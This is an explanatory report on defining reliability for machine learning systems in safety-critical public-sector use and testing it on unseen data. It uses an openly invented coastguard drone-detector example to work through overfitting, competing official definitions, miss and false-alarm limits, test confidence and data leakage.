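# Reliability of machine learning systems in safety-critical government use: defining it and testing it on unseen data

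## Learned systems, test data and the four parts of technical safety

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Public bodies use such systems for tasks such as predicting crop disease, sorting visa applications by risk and supporting medical diagnosis. Where lives depend on the output, a good record on past cases is not enough. The public body also needs grounds to expect that the system will keep working on new cases, a property engineers call reliability. Much of the evidence for reliability comes from testing the system on unseen data, meaning cases that influenced neither the fitting of the model nor any choice its developers made.

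Public bodies now face the question in rescue at sea, among other fields. *Plus efficaces que l'œil humain* (RTL, 2026) describes a trial of drones that use AI to help prevent drownings at Valras-Plage, on the French Mediterranean coast. The headline quotes a description of the drones as "more effective than the human eye". The US Navy is developing a system to alert a ship's crew when somebody goes overboard (Oliverio, *Navy deploys proof-of-concept Man Overboard Detection System*, 2026).

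The following example and its figures are invented. A coastguard flies drones over coastal waters on daylight patrols. Each drone sends still images ashore, where a learned system, the detector, gives every image a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it indicates a person in the water. If the score passes a threshold, an alarm sounds at the operations desk, and a duty officer looks at the image and decides whether to launch a lifeboat. The detector can miss a person in the water, in which case no alarm sounds and the person may die. It can also raise a false alarm over a seal, a buoy or a patch of foam. A false alarm takes a minute of the officer's time or leads to a wasted lifeboat launch, and if there are enough of them, the officers will start to ignore the alarms.

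### Fitting a model to examples

The detector's developers begin with several thousand drone images, and people label each one "person" or "no person". A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers recording the colour of each pixel, and the model is a long formula that turns this grid into a score. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their values are random at the start, so the early scores are useless.

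Training consists of repeated small corrections. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the formula and measures the gap between scores and labels as a single number, the loss. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves to the next batch. After many passes through the whole collection, the scores match the labels closely. The developers then freeze the parameters, and the detector is ready for use.

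Nobody writes down what a person in the water looks like. Training only adjusts the formula to agree with the labels of the training images, and a formula with millions of parameters can do that in many ways. It may come to respond to a head and shoulders above the surface, to the orange lifejackets that the volunteers happened to wear on the day of filming, or to accidental details of single images, and the training loss can be just as low in each case.

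### Why a perfect fit can fail on new cases

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. It describes a model as overfitted when it performs well on the data used to develop it but poorly on data it has not seen before. This happens partly because training data contain noise, such as a buoy labelled as a swimmer or a face hidden by glare. A model that fits such data perfectly has fitted the errors too. Real World Data Science (2024) explains that the more closely a model fits noisy data, the worse it fits any other dataset.

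In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took ordinary collections of labelled photographs and replaced the labels with random ones, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". The labels no longer had any connection to what the pictures showed, but the networks still fitted them perfectly, without any change to the settings of the training procedure.

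Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied how such networks handle pictures from outside the training set. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the true labels, then 20 more on random labels. The networks trained on true labels largely agreed with one another on new pictures. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near chance, about 10% for ten classes. As training went on, they also disagreed with one another more on new pictures while each became more confident in its answers, so a failing model may not show low confidence.

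No coastguard would train a detector on random labels, and overfitting in practice is a matter of degree. But the experiments settle one point: a near-perfect score on the training images is compatible with a useful detector and with a useless one, so it is not evidence for either. (Memorising is not the same thing as overfitting. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, treats them as distinct phenomena, and a model can store some odd training images and still do well on new ones. What counts against a model is the loss of performance on new cases.)

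Developers can make overfitting less likely by stopping training early or by adding a term to the loss that penalizes needless complexity. They still have to test the system on new images to find out whether this worked.

For this reason developers divide their data before they start. Hawkins and colleagues call for three separate sets:

- **Development data** serve to fit the parameters and to choose between candidate models. Machine learning researchers split them further into "training" and "validation" data.
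- **Internal test data** give the developers their own check on each candidate.
- **Verification data** stay hidden from the developers. A separate team uses them to check the model once the developers consider it fit for release.

A second held-back data set is needed because the internal test images no longer count as unseen once the developers have used them to choose a model. If the developers try forty candidates on those images and keep the best, they have picked the model that happens to suit the images, even though they fitted no parameter to them. Similarly, if they learn that the detector missed a particular swimmer in a dark wetsuit, they can add that image to the training set and the detector will find that swimmer, but it may still miss everybody else in a dark wetsuit. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers for this reason, so that a model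 has to cope with a whole class of difficulty and not only with the examples the developers have seen.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) divides technical safety into four objectives: accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Leslie wrote it as a guide for the British public sector at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A later workbook from the Institute uses the same four parts, with "performance" in place of accuracy. Not all official bodies use this division. The risk toolkit of CDDO, the UK government's digital and data office, includes reliability under technical robustness. The four-part scheme is still useful because a system can fail on any one objective while meeting the other three.

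**Accuracy** is the share of cases the system gets right on a stated set of data. Say the coastguard tests its detector on 10,000 images, of which 200 show a person in the water. The table gives the results at two alarm thresholds, next to those of a dummy detector that never raises an alarm.

| | High threshold | Low threshold | Never an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found, of 200 | 180 | 190 | 0 |
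| People missed | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms, on 9,800 empty images | 98 | 490 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Recall (share of people found) | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are real) | 65% | 28% | none raised |
| Total cost, if one missed person counts as 100 false alarms | 2,098 | 1,490 | 20,000 |

The dummy is 98.0% accurate because nearly all the sea is empty. Lowering the threshold finds ten more people but reduces accuracy by almost four percentage points, so a coastguard that went by accuracy alone would pick the worse setting. Leslie advises teams to refine or replace the measure when some errors matter more than others, either by weighting each kind of error or, for rare events, by using precision and recall. The weight of 100 in the last row is a judgement about the value of a life against wasted effort. The developers cannot derive it from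 the data, and the coastguard ought to make it openly.

Accuracy can fail while the other three properties remain intact. Suppose the detector misses 30 of every 100 people at every station and in every month, in fog and clear air alike, and nobody has tampered with it. It meets the coastguard's written requirement to find 70 in 100, but it still misses too many people, because whoever wrote the requirement never asked how many an experienced lookout would find.

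**Reliability**, in Leslie's account, means that a system behaves exactly as its designers intended and anticipated. A more testable definition is consistent performance to a stated requirement, on new cases, under stated conditions of use. Because it covers new cases, reliability differs from accuracy, which is measured on a particular set of existing cases. The 98.8% in the table describes performance on 10,000 existing images, and it depends on how many of them show a person. If half the images showed a person, the same detector at the same threshold would still find 90% of the people and clear 99% of the empty images, but its accuracy would be 94.5%.

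The coastguard wants to know how the system will perform on next winter's images, which do not exist yet. Forecasting this from the test result requires an argument that the test images resemble the future ones, that there are enough of them, and that they were not used to make any development choices. The same gap exists in the French verdict on drones and the human eye, which would be a statement of accuracy as a measurement off Valras-Plage in August. Applying it to a beach in Brittany in November would make it a claim of reliability, which would need much more support.

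Reliability can fail on its own when that argument is flawed. Suppose the test images came from the same flights as the training images. Neighbouring frames from one flight are almost identical, so the detector does very well on the test, and the 98.8% is a correct count. On new flights over the same waters, in the same weather, it finds 60 people in 100, although the test results suggested it would find 90. Conditions are no harder and nobody has attacked the system. The detector has overfitted to the training flights, and a test on images from those same flights could not reveal this.

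**Robustness** is how well performance holds when conditions become harder or differ from those planned for. Hawkins and colleagues ask for robustness requirements alongside performance requirements. In one of their examples, the performance requirement is that a component shall identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and the robustness requirements are that it shall do so across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. Suppose the coastguard's detector meets its requirement on every daylight patrol, but one evening a search runs past dusk and the share of people found falls to 40%. The test figure is still correct, and so is the reliability claim, because it covered only daylight.

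The line between the two properties depends on which operating conditions the coastguard listed. If it had included dusk, the same missed swimmers would have counted against reliability. A supplier can therefore protect a claim of reliability by narrowing the conditions the claim covers, and a buyer should read those conditions as closely as the headline figure.

**Security** means protecting the system, its data and its outputs from people who try to misuse or corrupt them. Leslie includes keeping the system available to its authorised users and keeping private information confidential, even under attack. For example, if an intruder used a stolen password to copy the coastguard's stored footage, including pictures of people whom the lifeboat crew pulled from the water, the breach would be serious even if every alarm still sounded when it should in good and bad weather.

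Real failures seldom fit under only one of the four parts. An attacker who adds doctored pictures to the training set has breached security, and the resulting detector may work normally until it meets an input the attacker chose. Leslie places such attacks under both robustness and security, which is reasonable because defending against them requires both. Assessing the four parts separately is still useful because each needs its own evidence; a password audit, for example, does not show whether the coastguard's detector works in fog.

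### What counts as safety-critical

A use of a learned system is safety-critical when a wrong or missing output can lead to death, injury or serious physical damage. In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a similar but broader definition in a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It classed a use of AI as "safety-impacting" if the output produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were safety-impacting, including control of nuclear reactors and traffic systems and "choosing to summon first responders to an emergency", which is close to the detector's job. The detector remains in this class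 even though a duty officer decides whether to launch the lifeboat, because the officer may have nothing to decide if no alarm sounds.

The memorandum had a separate category, "rights-impacting", for uses that affect a person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Systems that look for benefit fraud belong there. A wrong flag can do serious harm by cutting off a family's income. Unlike the death of a swimmer whom the detector missed, this harm comes through an official decision that the family can contest and the agency can reverse with back payment, although the reversal may come late and will not undo all the damage.

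Medical diagnosis and the assessment of suicide risk appeared on both of the memorandum's lists, and the US government has since dropped the division. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the memorandum and put rights and safety under the single heading of "high-impact" AI, with one set of minimum practices. The difference still matters for testing. An agency that checks benefit claims can catch some of its system's errors afterwards, through complaints and appeals, and should count those routes among its safeguards, but the coastguard has to find out beforehand how often its detector will miss someone.

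## Defining reliability so that it can be tested

Before the coastguard can test its detector, it has to decide which result would count as reliable. Government bodies define reliability in several ways, and a detector can pass a test based on one definition but fail a test based on another.

### The definitions in use and the tests they lead to

Leslie defines reliability as behaving exactly as the designers intended, so a tester runs the system and looks for departures from the developers' specification. The developers therefore set the pass mark. If they designed the detector to find 90 people in 100, one that finds 90 is reliable by this definition, even if the coastguard needed 98.

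The UK Ministry of Defence gives users more influence over what counts as reliable. Its official principle appears in *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl. The principle requires a system to meet both its design and deployment criteria and to perform within agreed limits. Deployment criteria come from the people who will use the system, so a developer cannot satisfy the principle just by setting easy design criteria.

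Software testers in the UK government use "reliability" in a sense closer to an IT department's. Boban (2025), writing for the Cross-Government Testing Community in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, defines it as stability of performance under varying conditions. The suggested tests are stress tests, endurance runs and fault injection, in which testers deliberately break a component or corrupt an input. In Boban's sample scorecard, a system passes on reliability because it ran for 24 hours without crashing. Accuracy is scored on a separate line, with a target of 90%. Testers have reason to separate the two, since crashes and wrong answers have different causes and need different repairs. But a senior official who reads only the "reliability" line may think the answers were good, when the result shows only that the system kept running.

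The Australian Government's *Statement 28*, part of a technical standard for AI, avoids that misunderstanding. Agencies must test the reliability of the system's output through long stress tests, simulated edge cases (rare or borderline inputs) and operation under extreme conditions. Running without crashing is not enough if the answers are wrong. However, the statement sets no pass mark, so two agencies could run the same test, get the same figures and reach opposite verdicts.

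Documents also disagree about whether reliability is part of robustness or the reverse. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) makes reliability a core component of robustness. A reliable system should "consistently perform as intended across all expected scenarios" during its life, and if something unexpected happens it should respond consistently, limit the harm and warn the staff. ISO/IEC's technical specification on the quality of AI systems (2024) instead makes robustness an attribute of reliability. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, lists robustness separately but includes resistance to doctored inputs among five measures of reliability. The other four are performance on data like the training data, performance on slightly different data, the ability to recognise very different data,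 and calibration, meaning agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. The group gives no rule for combining the five, and one article it cites for them is titled "Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability".

Engineers who build pumps or engines think of reliability as survival over time, and the US standards agency, NIST, has carried that idea over to AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, contains a definition from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723: the ability to work as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". (NIST is revising the framework. The White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which leaves this definition alone.)

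Stating the time and the conditions is useful, but the words "without failure" are harder to apply to a detector. If 50 people in the water come into the drones' view in a year, and the detector has an independent 2% chance of missing each of them, the chance that it finds all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Read literally, the definition would not be met in almost two years out of three. It would be met even less often if the detector were used on twice as many patrols, although the detector would be no worse at spotting people. For a system that responds to separate demands, the chance of failure on one demand is more informative. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, and here a demand is one person coming into view.

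*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability, for computer systems in general, as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A dependable system must avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Reliability, defined as continuity of correct service, is one attribute of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. By this definition, one missed swimmer is a failure of service, but the system is undependable only if such misses are too frequent or too severe over a period. Avižienis and colleagues therefore want the specification to state what frequency and severity of failure are acceptable in a given environment of use, which gives a tester a number to check.

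The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, uses "dependability" in much the same sense, to mean how far a user can rely on the system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The level of confidence in the system must match the reliance that people place on it. The ministry declines to provide a scale and leaves the officials who own the risk to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The same detector might then be dependable enough to assist a lookout who is watching the sea anyway, but not to replace the lookout.

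To see how much the definitions differ, suppose a supplier delivers a detector designed to find 90 people in 100. In a trial on new flights, it finds 90 in 100 by day and 40 in 100 after dusk. Its server runs for 24 hours without a crash. The coastguard can tolerate missing 2 people in 100, and it expects some searches to run past dusk.

| Definition of reliability or dependability | What the tester checks | Result |
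|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the designers intended (Leslie) | Daylight result against the design target of 90 in 100 | Pass |
| Stable performance, as on Boban's sample scorecard | Crashes in 24 hours | Pass |
| Performs as intended in all expected scenarios (UK Government) | Daylight and dusk results against the design target | Fail at dusk |
| Works without failure for a given time (NIST) | Any miss in a year with 50 people in view | Fail, with a probability of 99.5% |
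| No failures more frequent than acceptable (Avižienis and colleagues) | Daylight miss rate of 10% against a limit of 2% | Fail |

A detector could also fail the 24-hour crash test and still stay within the coastguard's limit on misses, for example if it finds 99 people in 100 but its server restarts for a minute every night. A buyer who reads that a system is "reliable" should therefore ask which test it passed.

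This report earlier defined reliability as consistent performance to a stated requirement, on new cases, under stated conditions of use. That definition draws on several of the definitions above. The conditions come from the engineering tradition, and the requirement serves the same purpose as the "acceptable" rate of failure in Avižienis and colleagues. The definition does not settle how to treat dusk, which is discussed below under operating conditions. Two objections raise doubts about whether anyone can apply it to a learned system.

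### A system that is always wrong is consistent

Leslie calls reliability a measure of consistency. By that definition alone, the dummy detector from the earlier test, which never raises an alarm, would be highly reliable, because it gives the same answer in every month and every kind of weather, even though it finds nobody. The TAID Working Group calls this kind of consistency repeatability, which is how closely measurements agree when the same operator repeats them within a short time, in the same place and with the same equipment. The standard deviation of the results measures repeatability, and for the dummy it is zero. For reliability, the group requires results to be consistently correct.

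"Correct" has meaning only in relation to a requirement, so the objection applies to a definition based on consistency alone but not to one that includes a requirement. The requirement may itself be wrong, however, which raises the objection again in another form. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by recognising that a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. On their account, the detector described earlier, which met its written requirement to find 70 people in 100, would still fail because rescue at sea needs more than that.

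It is more practical to call that detector reliable and the requirement bad, because different people have to check the two things. A tester can count misses and compare the count with the number in the specification, but this can't show whether the specification asks for too little. People who know how long someone survives in cold water, and what else the coastguard can use, have to judge that. Engineers call the tester's check verification and the other validation. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report of the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes verification as making sure that a system meets its specification, and validation as making sure that it solves the right problem for its user. The report gives the example of a clinician who needs a level of accuracy that a less sensitive setting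 would not require.

### What a learned system can conform to

The other objection is more serious. Saying that a system performs to a requirement suggests that somebody can trace where the requirement takes effect inside the system, which nobody can do with a learned system.

The Ministry of Defence describes ordinary software engineering as having layers of requirements. Requirements on the whole system lead to high-level software requirements, which set out what the software must do. These lead to low-level requirements, which set out how it will do it, and then to the code and tests. Engineers keep records that let them trace these links in both directions. One part of the coastguard's drone works this way. A high-level requirement might be that the drone returns with enough charge to land safely. The low-level requirement is that it turns for home when the battery falls to 25%, and a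 line of code implements this. An inspector can trace the requirement to that line of code, or trace the line back to the requirement that justifies it.

The detector also has a high-level requirement, which is to raise an alarm when an image shows a person in the water. But no inspector can trace any one of its several million parameters to the requirement it serves. The ministry acknowledges that traceability is often lost at the low level, in both directions, which makes it hard to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed down to it.

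It proposes that where a high-level requirement breaks down into low-level requirements, developers should document and trace them as usual. Where the system learns the behaviour instead, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirement must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed.

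For the detector, "find people whatever they are wearing" would become requirements on the images. They must show people in dark wetsuits, lifejackets and ordinary clothes, and they must come from the same type of camera as the drones carry. Rare cases may need to make up a larger share of the training images than they do at sea, so that the model learns to recognise them. An inspector can check each of these requirements and can see from the records whether anything is missing, such as images of children.

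Requirements on the algorithm and data limit what a model can learn but do not determine it, so somebody still has to measure what the finished model does. The ministry accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an individual decision, and it relies on testing to establish the overall performance and risk. It considers behaviour reliable if it meets the intended outcomes within acceptable criteria, even if it is not entirely predictable. Conformity is therefore judged statistically, because the requirement sets how often the detector must be right over a whole population of images and does not specify the result for any particular image.

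Still, nobody can read the detector's parameters and tell what it will do with a kayaker in a red hat, whereas a programmer who reads the battery rule can tell what the drone will do at 24% charge even if nobody has tried it. Any claim about how the detector will handle untested images depends on how closely they resemble the tested ones. The ministry uses "assurance risk" to mean the weakness that vague requirements, lost traceability and unpredictable behaviour introduce into the assurance process. It states that in some applications this risk will be too great and teams must not adopt AI. For systems with major risks or worse, it wants a recorded argument for using AI instead of another approach. The coastguard could make that argument for the detector, because nobody knows how to write rules that pick a human head out of breaking waves, but not for the battery, which a written rule can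 handle.

### Task and operating conditions

The coastguard can now write a requirement that a tester could check. Its first entry is the task, which is to raise an alarm at the operations desk when a drone image shows at least one person in the water. This task excludes planning the drone's route and the officer's decision to launch a lifeboat. The coastguard needs separate requirements for both, because even a perfect detector cannot help a person whom no camera photographed.

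Next come the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The Ministry of Defence insists on them because no one can expect an AI system to be reliable outside the context for which its developers designed it, or to be free of errors inside it. Teams must define the context clearly and communicate it to the operators and to whoever owns the risk. They must also have measures in place to limit the system's behaviour, and these limits may concern place, time or function. For the detector, the coastguard writes:

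- waters within five kilometres of the shore at four named stations;
- sunrise to sunset, with visibility of at least two kilometres and wind no stronger than force 6;
- still images from the current camera, at a height of 40 to 80 metres;
- a trained duty officer at the operations desk.

The list excludes dusk, when the detector found only 40 people in 100. This exclusion is legitimate if the coastguard actually stops relying on the detector at sunset. The ministry requires teams to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs that fall outside the intended design but can reasonably be expected. Here, the system could display a notice at sunset that it is no longer in use, and a lookout could take over watching the live pictures. Without such an arrangement, excluding dusk would improve the figures without making swimmers safer.

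A buyer also has to compare the conditions a product was built for with those in which it will be used. The ministry calls this difference the "military delta" when the armed forces acquire a civilian robot or autonomous system, and tells them to identify it and test for any drop in performance. A coastguard that buys a detector designed for beach lifeguards faces a similar difference. The detector may have been developed mostly with images of swimmers in bright trunks on calm August afternoons, and with none of fully dressed people who have fallen from fishing boats.

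The limits on the list are not sufficient, because the miss rate also depends on how common each kind of case is within them. Suppose that 5% of the people who come into view wear dark wetsuits, and that the detector misses 30% of them and 0.5% of everybody else. Its overall miss rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 2%. If the share of dark wetsuits rises to 20% in winter, the miss rate rises to 6.4%, although the detector is the same and every flight is within the listed conditions.

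The requirement therefore has to include the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of case occurs in real use, and the test has to reflect it. NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and says that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. The coastguard should insist on separate results, so that whoever decides on deployment sees the 30% as well as the 2%.

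### What counts as a miss

A drone passing over a swimmer takes several images, so the coastguard can count either the images in which the detector misses a person or the people it misses in every image. In the earlier test each person appeared in one image, so the two counts were the same. In service they can differ greatly. Suppose each person appears in three images and the detector misses a person in 27% of images. If the errors were independent, it would miss someone in all three just under 2% of the time (0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27), and so would meet a 2% limit on missed people.

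The errors will not be independent, because someone in a dark wetsuit is hard to see in every image. The tester therefore can't calculate the miss rate for people from the miss rate for images, and has to count people directly. The coastguard defines a miss as a person in the water who comes into the camera's view and for whom no alarm sounds within one minute of the first image. This applies whatever the cause, including a server crash, so the count also covers what the 24-hour crash test was meant to check.

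The testers also need to know who was really in the water. The definition of accuracy that NIST quotes, again from ISO/IEC TS 5723, refers to closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". For most image collections, the accepted values are labels that people attached after looking at the pictures. If glare hides a swimmer's head, the labeller will miss it as well as the detector. The test will then count the detector's silence as correct, and the miss rate will come out too low in the conditions where detection is hardest. The coastguard can avoid this by putting volunteers with position trackers in the water, with a safety boat close by, so that the record of who was there does not depend on anyone spotting them.

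### Weighing misses against false alarms

A limit on misses is easy to meet on its own, because a detector that raises an alarm for every image never misses anyone. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, and the coastguard has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss.

In the earlier test, the detector found ten more people at the low threshold than at the high threshold but raised 392 more false alarms, or about 39 for each additional person found. Any coastguard that considers a missed person worse than 39 false alarms should prefer the low threshold, so the weight of 100 in that table did not need to be exact.

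But 2% of the test images showed a person, and the share at sea is far smaller. Suppose that the drones send 2,000 images a day, or 730,000 a year, and that 50 people come into view each year. If the error rates from the test carry over, the low threshold finds 2.5 more people a year than the high one and raises about 29,200 more false alarms. That is almost 11,700 extra false alarms for each additional person found, compared with 39 in the test. With a weight of 100, the high threshold is now much the better choice, which reverses the recommendation from the test even though the detector has not changed.

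A coastguard that noticed this would probably conclude that its weight was wrong. At one minute each, 11,700 false alarms take about 195 hours of an officer's time, and most people would think that time well spent if it found someone who might otherwise drown. One minute is optimistic, however, because some false alarms lead to a wasted launch, and officers who see many in a row learn to ignore the next. The consequences of errors should be worked out from the numbers expected in service, not from the make-up of a test set. It is also easier to ask officers how many false alarms they can handle than to ask anyone how many a life is worth. In this example the officers agree to check 100 a day, which takes an hour and forty minutes and corresponds to false alarms on 5% of empty images.

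The limit on misses uses the share of people missed because that share, unlike accuracy and precision, does not depend on how much empty sea the test includes. Precision is still worth reporting to the officers because, on the figures above and with three images per person, even a detector that met both limits would raise more than two hundred false alarms for every correct one.

### Setting the tolerable rate

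NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. The coastguard can base its threshold on the harm that misses cause, the performance of whatever the detector replaces, or what is customary in the field.

Starting from harm means counting the people the system would miss. With 50 people in view each year, a miss rate of 10% means five missed people, 5% means two or three, and 2% means one. Some of them will survive because somebody on shore saw them and called. This approach makes the coastguard state how many missed people it would accept, and it fits the Ministry of Defence's rule that evidence should be proportionate to the risk of failure. But no number of missed people is plainly acceptable. The total also grows with the number of patrols, so a limit on yearly misses could penalize a coastguard for searching more of the sea, even if it saves more people by doing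 so.

Comparing the detector with existing practice avoids that problem, because the public already lives with existing practice. Guidance differs on what the comparison can prove. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the training cards produced with Dstl, makes it a minimum requirement that a system replacing people or established methods be at least as reliable as they are. JSP 936 allows the comparison to serve as an argument for acceptance. Where existing performance targets are still acceptable, a team may aim to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the old one, and where AI replaces human decisions, assurers may be able to argue that it adds no risk.

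The difference between a minimum requirement and sufficient grounds for acceptance matters if the old practice was poor. Suppose lookouts who watch the same pictures miss 7 people in 100. Using that rate as a minimum requirement rules out any detector that misses more, but treating it as sufficient lets in a detector that misses three or four people a year. The ministry tells teams to consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, so the policy does not excuse them from thinking about harm.

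Even if the detector and the lookouts miss the same number of people overall, they may also miss different people. If lookouts are good at spotting dark wetsuits and the detector is bad at it, swimmers in dark wetsuits are in more danger with the detector, while others are safer. Human errors also vary, so one lookout may see a swimmer whom another missed, whereas four stations that run the same model will all tend to miss the same kind of person. Before making these comparisons, the coastguard has to measure its lookouts on the same flights as the detector, because a guess about human performance would be a weak basis for a limit. Few organisations have ever tested their staff in this way.

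The remaining option is to adopt a norm from the field. This saves work and makes suppliers easier to compare, but a target is only useful if it states the measure and the conditions. Boban's sample scorecard has an illustrative target of 90% accuracy. If the coastguard adopted it, the dummy detector would pass with 98.0%. *Measuring Reliability* refers defence teams to a library of earlier projects to find out what kind of testing proved appropriate. Those records could become a norm, but the library belongs to Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public, so a civilian coastguard cannot simply look up the answer.

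In the example, the coastguard decides that it could justify missing at most one person a year. This gives a limit of 2%, stricter than the 7% its lookouts achieve. The figure is a judgement, and the coastguard should publish its reasoning with it.

### The confidence demanded

As well as the 2% limit, a tester needs a rule for when to pass the detector. Suppose the coastguard tested the detector on 200 people and passed it if it missed no more than four, or 2%. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would still pass about 28% of such tests by luck.

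The requirement therefore includes a level of confidence. "Shown with 95% confidence" means that the coastguard designs the test so that a detector with a true miss rate above 2% would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on how good the detectors submitted for testing are. If nearly all of them are bad, most of those that pass may be bad ones that passed by chance. The 95% is a convention. The ministry wants the level of confidence to match the risk posed by failure, and a coastguard that planned to dismiss its lookouts could reasonably demand 99%, which would require a larger test.

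Boban advises teams to record their target values at the start of a project, when they are planning it. The order is important because people who have already seen a result of 5% will find reasons why 5% is tolerable. The coastguard accordingly writes its requirement before the supplier delivers anything:

> On patrols within the listed operating conditions, and with the expected mix of people and clothing, the detector misses at most 2% of people in the water, shown with 95% confidence. It raises false alarms on at most 5% of empty images. A person counts as missed if no alarm sounds within one minute of the first image that shows them, whatever the cause.

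The detector from the earlier test does not meet this requirement at either threshold. It missed 10% of people at the high threshold and 5% at the low one. It would find more people at an even lower threshold, but the low threshold already produces false alarms on 5% of empty images, the most the officers agreed to handle, so the developers will have to build a better model.

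## Setting aside data the system has never seen

Suppose the supplier rebuilds the detector and reports that it misses 1% of people and raises false alarms on 4% of empty images. Both figures are within the coastguard's limits, but the supplier measured them on its own test images, and the requirement is about people no drone has photographed yet.

Nobody can measure how the detector performs on those people before it goes into service. A test result describes only the images tested, and performance on any other image has to be inferred. Deployed models are also certain to meet conditions that their training data did not represent, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force.

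Unseen data are the best available stand-in for the future. Like next winter's swimmers, the swimmers in the verification images are new to the detector, so it cannot find them by having memorised the pictures. How much the coastguard can conclude from the result depends on several assumptions.

### What the inference assumes

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual reasoning. It starts from a "true" distribution of cases, D, which for the coastguard would be all the images its patrols could produce, each with the correct label. The coastguard wants to know the population error, L_D, which is the probability that the model is wrong on a case drawn at random from D. Nobody can compute L_D, because nobody has the whole of D. Testers therefore take a sample, S, measure the test error, L_S, which is the fraction of cases in S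 that the model gets wrong, and assume that L_D is about the same. Recht and colleagues point out that essentially all evaluation in machine learning rests on this assumption.

For the coastguard, the assumption is reasonable if:

- the test cases come from the same population as the future ones, and each kind of case is as common in the test as at sea (or the tester corrects for the difference);
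- the cases are separate, so that a hundred frames of one volunteer count as one person;
- no test case influenced the model;
- the record of who was in the water is right;
- there are enough cases, which the next section takes up.

The coastguard can control who has the images, and so make sure that no test case influenced the model. It has much less control over whether the test resembles the future. It can compare the wind, light and clothing on the test flights with last year's patrol logs, but there are no logs yet for next winter. Any forecast from the test therefore depends on next winter's patrols being much like the test flights.

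### Splitting by person, place and time

Developers often have a single collection of data and must divide it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that developers commonly hold back 10 to 30% for testing, some of which may go to outside testers. It recommends that professional testers help divide the data.

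Picking test images at random, the simplest method, fails for drone images because the same people end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose each volunteer appears in five images and a random fifth of all images goes into the test set. For any given test image, the chance that the volunteer's other four images are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. For the other 99.84% of test images, the detector has already trained on the same person, probably in the same clothes and light.

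Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe the same mistake in medicine. One study of tissue samples claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but used different observations of the same patients for training and testing. They also cite pneumonia models that learned from one hospital's images and did not generalize to another's, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. A test of a forecasting model is also flawed if the test set contains data from before the training period, because the developers have then built the model with information from the future.

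The remedy is to assign each group of related images to either the training set or the test set. All images of the same volunteer go into one set, as do all images from the same flight, and the test flights take place after the training flights.

The groups that must be kept apart in training and test data depend on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan treat links between training and test cases as leakage unless the claim is about cases with the same links. The coastguard will use the detector at four named stations, where the same headlands and buoys will be in view every day, so training and test flights may both include those stations. The swimmers will not be people from the training data, so no volunteer may appear in both sets. If the coastguard later wants to use the detector at a fifth station, it will need a test on a station that the developers left out of the training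 data entirely.

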